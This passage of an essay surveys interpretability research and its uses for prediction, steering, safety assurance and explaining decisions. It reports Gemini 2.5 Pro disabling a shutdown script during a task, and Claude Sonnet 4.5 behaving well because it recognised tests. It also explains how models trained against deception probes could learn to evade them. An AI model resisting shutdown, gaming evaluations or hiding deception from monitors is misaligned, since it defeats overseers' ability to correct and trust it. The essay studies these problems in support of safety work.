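If each coefficient in S stands for a recognisable concept, a person can see what the sparse probe relies on. The team therefore predicted that the probe would be less easily misled by coincidences in the training data and would work better on new kinds of data, but this prediction was mostly wrong. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on autoencoders also failed when the data changed. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model).

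These comparisons suited probes because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and could collect labelled examples of it. The results therefore provide little evidence about searching for things nobody has thought of, a task for which the team still considers autoencoders powerful. For example, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using autoencoders to study why language models invent facts when they found directions that seemed to be active only for people and things the model could recall facts about. Steering along these directions could make a model output an invented answer instead of "I don't know", or output "I don't know" in response to a simple question.

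### Changing what it does

An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour has to know something the behaviour depends on, so a description is not enough. Joshi and colleagues point to cases in which a probe read a property accurately, but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change what the model did. But the engineer may need only one value that reliably changes the behaviour when she adjusts it, and she does not have to know how the model computes that value.

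Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme relies heavily on this. Nanda's team used to try to reverse-engineer networks completely, but came to share some of Hendrycks and Hiscott's disappointment with the results. The team now advises researchers to pick a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, and then a proxy task to measure progress towards it on today's models. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as rewording a prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and turning to complicated ones only when those fail.

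In one project the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without altering the data. After several ideas failed, they tried removing the directions for the unwanted concept from the model's activations. This could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. They had to find the right directions and show that removing them worked, but they did not need to find a circuit.

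Sometimes engineers don't need to look inside the model. Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a series of maths problems on a computer. The researchers told the model that the computer would shut it down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, occasionally even when they had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

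The experiment intervenes on the prompt and gives a high-level causal explanation: the model resisted because the original prompt didn't specify which instruction took priority. The experiment is less conclusive about the model's motives, because a model with some tendency to keep itself running but a stronger tendency to follow explicit priorities would have responded to the new prompt in the same way.

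An engineer who makes several changes to a model at once needs evidence about their combined effect. Joshi and colleagues note that edits to a model's stored facts do not combine reliably. Task vectors, which are differences between a model's weights before and after training on a task, can be added together, but nobody yet knows under what conditions the same is true of steering directions.

### What behavioural tests have missed

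Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides a striking recent case for looking inside a model. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% on Anthropic's usual tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and it behaved well in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic built a steering vector for this recognition and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

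Running more of the same tests could not have revealed this. Suppose that a model recognises a share a of its tests, misbehaves at rate r₁ when it recognises a test, and at rate r₂ when it does not. The tests will measure

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

If r₁ is 0 and the model recognises every test, the measured rate is 0 whatever r₂ is. If it instead recognises 90% of them and r₂ is 8%, the measured rate is 0.8%, a tenth of the rate that matters.

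However, the 8% figure has two possible explanations. Subtracting the vector may have revealed how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, or it may have caused misbehaviour directly by disturbing the model. Google DeepMind calls distinguishing between these a core difficulty. Lindsey's team also found that subtracting some vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests at all without making it misbehave more, so what the model writes about tests does not fully show what an edit has changed. Researchers can check for direct disruption by making equally large edits in unrelated directions. If those also produced a rate near 8%, the original result would be weak evidence about the effect of recognising tests. Even if the first explanation is right, 8% could be too low, because subtracting the vector only partly suppressed the recognition.

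The vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and the autoencoders Anthropic had available did not beat it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December talk, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for simple methods tied to concrete goals. The case shows that engineers can get important results from a partial understanding of a model, and that behavioural tests can fail in a way that only an internal intervention exposed.

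In other cases, researchers plant the problem themselves, so they know the right answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic, where he is chief executive. A red team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several blue teams had to find out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much the tools helped, because the teams could also study the model's behaviour and other evidence. A planted flaw may also look different inside a network from one that arises naturally in training.

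### Assuring safety in conditions nobody has tested

Amodei wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, a checkup with a high probability of detecting a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards. This is much more demanding than finding one planted flaw. Developers would scan a model, correct any problems with further training, and scan it again. He argues that behaviour alone is an unreliable guide to deception, much as you can't reliably find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him.

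Testing supports limited conclusions. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate on inputs of the same kind is probably below about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. But this estimate applies to real use only if the tests resemble it, so it doesn't cover kinds of input that the tests left out, or a model that can distinguish tests from real use.

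A medical scan is a description, and doctors can diagnose a tumour from it without knowing what caused the tumour, because they have compared many scans with confirmed diagnoses. AI researchers have very few confirmed cases of models deceiving naturally, so they would have to rely on planted examples or on causal knowledge of how deception works in a model. Google DeepMind suggests collecting natural examples first, such as models that lie about having faked a test, and says it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until better examples exist.

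Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and separately said he would bet strongly on a true MRI for AI within five to ten years. By his figures, Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, it had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts. Anthropic's later global workspace study also covered only a small part of a model's activations.

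*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reply to Amodei, disputes that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. It acknowledges the appeal of the argument that a deceptive system could say whatever people want to hear but would seem to have more trouble faking its internal processes. Its author used to accept that argument but no longer does.

Nanda instead recommended to 80,000 Hours a portfolio of methods, each of which adds some confidence. How much a portfolio adds depends on whether its methods miss the same models. If two checks each miss one deceptive model in ten, and their failures are independent, together they miss one in 100. If both miss the same models, the second check adds nothing. An internal check and a behavioural check are more likely to miss different models than two behavioural checks are, which is a good argument for interpretability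 even if it never works like an MRI.

Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, still wants to understand networks fully. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay giving his personal view, offers two reasons. The first is that understanding a mechanism helps to distinguish hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is scheming or that it is not. Gao compares this to using a debugger to inspect a running program instead of adding print statements that show a few values at a time. The second is that future models may differ greatly from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of which changes would break it.

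Gao also argues that ambitious research has ways to measure progress. Researchers can replace a network's activations with those that a written explanation predicts, and check whether the network still performs well. They can also use causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest existing measures, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

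Gao's evidence of progress is that explanations have become much smaller. The 2022 account of GPT-2's circuit for sentences about giving covered more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLP layers. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be readable instead of interpreting an existing one. He thinks the technique could be extended to existing models, and that a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, is within reach. He accepts that complete understanding may be impossible.

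One reader of the essay replied that it almost certainly is. AI models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that might overturn the answer. The reader added that if researchers settle for good arguments short of proof, it is unclear how ambitious interpretability differs from pragmatic interpretability.

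Another reader's answer to this seems the best. Pragmatic methods usually produce a signal, such as a probe's score, and developers will be tempted to train models until the signal looks good. Such training rewards models for hiding the problem from the probe. A developer who understood where the behaviour came from could correct the cause and would be harder to fool. Even partial understanding would give some of this advantage.

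Google DeepMind's team also calls complete reverse engineering far out of reach. Autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and when researchers disable one component of a network, others often compensate and hide its effect. Modern models also act over many steps and use outside tools, which makes their computations much longer. The team wants ambitious work to continue, but to be judged by its results on practical tasks. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six current orientations. The others include studying how models develop during training and getting models to interpret themselves.

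### Why a proxy can mislead

Joshi and colleagues also apply their warning about new inputs to proxy tasks. They argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if the evidence rules out other explanations for that success. For example, Google DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector might respond only when a model's written reasoning contains an explicit admission, such as "I should lie now".

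Suppose a test set contains 500 lies, all with such an admission. A detector that responds to admissions and one that responds to something common to all lies would both catch all 500. If only 20% of lies in real use come with an admission, the first detector would catch 20% of them and the second would still catch them all. Adding 50 lies without admissions to the test set would distinguish the two detectors, while adding another 5,000 with admissions would not.

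The pragmatists already recommend this sort of test. They tell researchers to keep asking how a proxy might diverge from what they care about and to try their methods on different data. A researcher who has thought of a rival explanation can therefore often test it without any theory of the network. Testing is harder when nobody has thought of the rival explanation, or when nobody can reproduce the relevant conditions, such as real deployment for a model that recognises tests. Looking inside the model may reveal that it depends on something unexpected, and may be the only way to find out what it would do in conditions that can't be reproduced. Pragmatists therefore have a reason to want more understanding than the proxy task requires.

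The theory of transportability gives conditions under which a causal effect found in one population holds in another. Joshi and colleagues would like to use it to predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on. Whether it can do this is still an open question, so for now the theory cannot replace tests on varied data.

Description is therefore least adequate for assurance, which requires a causal explanation that covers the untested conditions and a limit on how much that explanation leaves out. Compact proofs provide both, but only for very small networks. For a large model, a regulator has to combine weaker evidence and accept that some risk remains.

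### Justifying a decision to the person affected

People who want to challenge a decision have little use for a circuit diagram. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, John Zerilli defends the common practice of giving them a simplified account instead. Critics object that such accounts are incomplete and often do not follow the steps the network took to reach its output. Zerilli replies that we normally accept reasons as a sufficient explanation of human decisions. If a city council bans tall buildings, for example, residents want to know that it hoped to protect the area's parks, and brain scans of the councillors would not help them judge the decision.

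Zerilli's argument draws on Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, which is far easier than tracing its code or its electrons. In Zerilli's account, anything that plays the role of beliefs in predicting a machine's decisions is enough, and he doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs.

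Zerilli requires such an explanation to be brief enough for the person to understand and to predict the system's decisions reliably, including decisions about new cases. For example, a network might assess whether prisoners will reoffend, and a summary of what it has learned might include the rule "high risk if the offence is more serious than level 8 and the prisoner is over 21". If the rest of the summary concerns only repeat offences and bad behaviour in prison, anyone can predict a low score for a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence was at level 7. If the summary revealed that the network counted a prisoner's Hispanic heritage against him, he could contest his score on that basis without knowing anything about the network's neurons.

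An explanation can predict a model's outputs accurately and still give the wrong reason for them. Zerilli discusses a risk model that uses age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well, although race is not an input to the model. He calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it picks up a real pattern. That is true for someone investigating whether the system disadvantages a group. But the explanation could be seriously unhelpful to an individual prisoner, because changing the race on his file would not change his score, while correcting a mistaken arrest record might.

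So the explanation should name inputs that the decision depended on. People can check this causal claim without access to the network's internals, as with the loan applicant's debt. Amodei mentions mortgage decisions, which lenders are legally required to explain, as an area where people can't use AI because they can't see inside it. If Zerilli is right, lenders may not need to see inside the network to explain these decisions to applicants, though this doesn't settle whether a short explanation would satisfy a particular law.

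Zerilli accepts that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary, for example to repair a malfunction. Brief explanations also fail when a decision depends about equally on many factors. If all 80 inputs to a network had the same influence, naming three of them would leave out more than 96% of the explanation. Sometimes even a full account of the network would not be enough. One medical system learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. This was probably because doctors treated them more aggressively, which nobody could have discovered by examining the network.

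His argument also assumes that the system has no deceptive motives. That was reasonable for the classifiers he was writing about, which only learn to reproduce labels. The assumption is much less safe for a language model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, especially if the model itself gives the explanation. A company that relied on a language model for such decisions would need to check the stated reasons against what happens when the inputs change.

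### Understanding how networks work

Scientists want to know why networks behave as they do, even when no application depends on the answer. Descriptions and classifications are legitimate results in this research, as they were in Hodgkin's work on neurons, but the eventual aim is a causal explanation at whatever level suits the phenomenon.

A project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin shows what this can look like. They wanted to know what a language model learns when developers train it to reason through problems step by step. They started by comparing the trained model's predictions with those of the base model, the version before this training, at each token of the trained model's answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

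D = sum over tokens x of p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the reasoning model gives to token x, and q(x) is the base model's probability. If only two tokens are possible and the reasoning model gives the first one 50%, D is about 0.005 when the base model gives that token 45% and about 1.6 when the base model gives it 1%.

The models made similar predictions almost everywhere. The large differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered a step. When the researchers had the base model continue from "Wait", it was reasonably good at reconsidering too. This suggested that the base model already had the skill but did not use it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to steer the base model toward reconsidering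 a step. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The first result is a description, and the experiment turns it into a high-level causal explanation. That explanation does not cover how the reasoning model detects the right moment to reconsider, which would be a natural subject for a circuit study.

Google DeepMind's team wants even curiosity-driven research to end with an objective test of this kind. It advises limiting open-ended exploration to a set period, and itself aims for two weeks. Lindsey's group instead explores a model's internals until it finds something interesting, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The work on recognising tests began this way, when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Google DeepMind's team regards the group as unusually successful, but attributes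 this partly to the group's early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

### Standards for reading a paper

Someone reading an interpretability paper can begin by asking what its result is for, and then look for the evidence that this purpose requires.

| Purpose | Kind of account needed | What the paper should report |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction in familiar conditions | A description | Accuracy on new data, compared with an ordinary probe or a simple prompt |
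| Changing behaviour | A causal claim about whatever the researchers changed | The size of the effect, edits of equal size in unrelated directions, side effects, and a comparison with prompting or further training |
| Assurance in untested conditions | A causal explanation covering those conditions | The rival explanations tested, the conditions covered, how often the method misses a known problem, and what remains unexplained |
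| Justifying a decision | A short account of the inputs that mattered | Whether changing those inputs changes the decision, and how well the account predicts decisions in similar cases |
| Scientific understanding | A causal explanation at the level of the question | A prediction that could have failed, and whether the result holds in other models |

Comparisons with simpler methods matter most when a paper offers a new tool. Detecting harmful requests with 90% accuracy is a poor result for a sparse autoencoder if an ordinary probe reaches 95% with much less compute. Such comparisons matter less when the contribution is an insight. Venhoff and Arcuschin's experiment would have been just as informative if they had located the differences between their models in another way.

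The final test should also not depend entirely on the field's own concepts. Google DeepMind gives the example of an autoencoder direction that affects the model's output and has a label suggesting awareness of being tested. The team considers this weaker evidence than showing that a vector built from prompts about testing makes the model use blackmail more often. The first result depends on the label being right, whereas anyone can check the second from the model's behavior.

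Any paper that makes causal claims should state the assumptions that Lin and Liu ask researchers to disclose, whatever the paper's purpose. Omitting an assumption does more harm in some cases than in others. An engineer who wrongly assumes that an edit has no side effects may discover the mistake when she tests the edited model. But if a regulator wrongly assumes that a model cannot recognise its tests, the mistake may not be discovered until people are using the model.

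The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would meet some of these standards but not others. It is strong evidence that the 0% misbehaviour rate on the original tests was not a reason to trust the model. If edits in unrelated directions have much less effect, it is also good evidence that recognising tests was suppressing misbehaviour. It does not establish that the model would misbehave in 8% of similar situations in real use, or that it would behave well in situations unlike those in the tests.

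A reader should also find out whether developers have trained the model against the paper's measure. A probe for deception may be accurate on a model if developers have never used it in training. If they then reward the model for low scores on the probe, a later low score could mean that the model has stopped deceiving people or that it has learned to deceive them in a way the probe does not detect. The paper's reported accuracy would no longer apply, and someone would have to retest the probe on lies the retrained model is known to have told.
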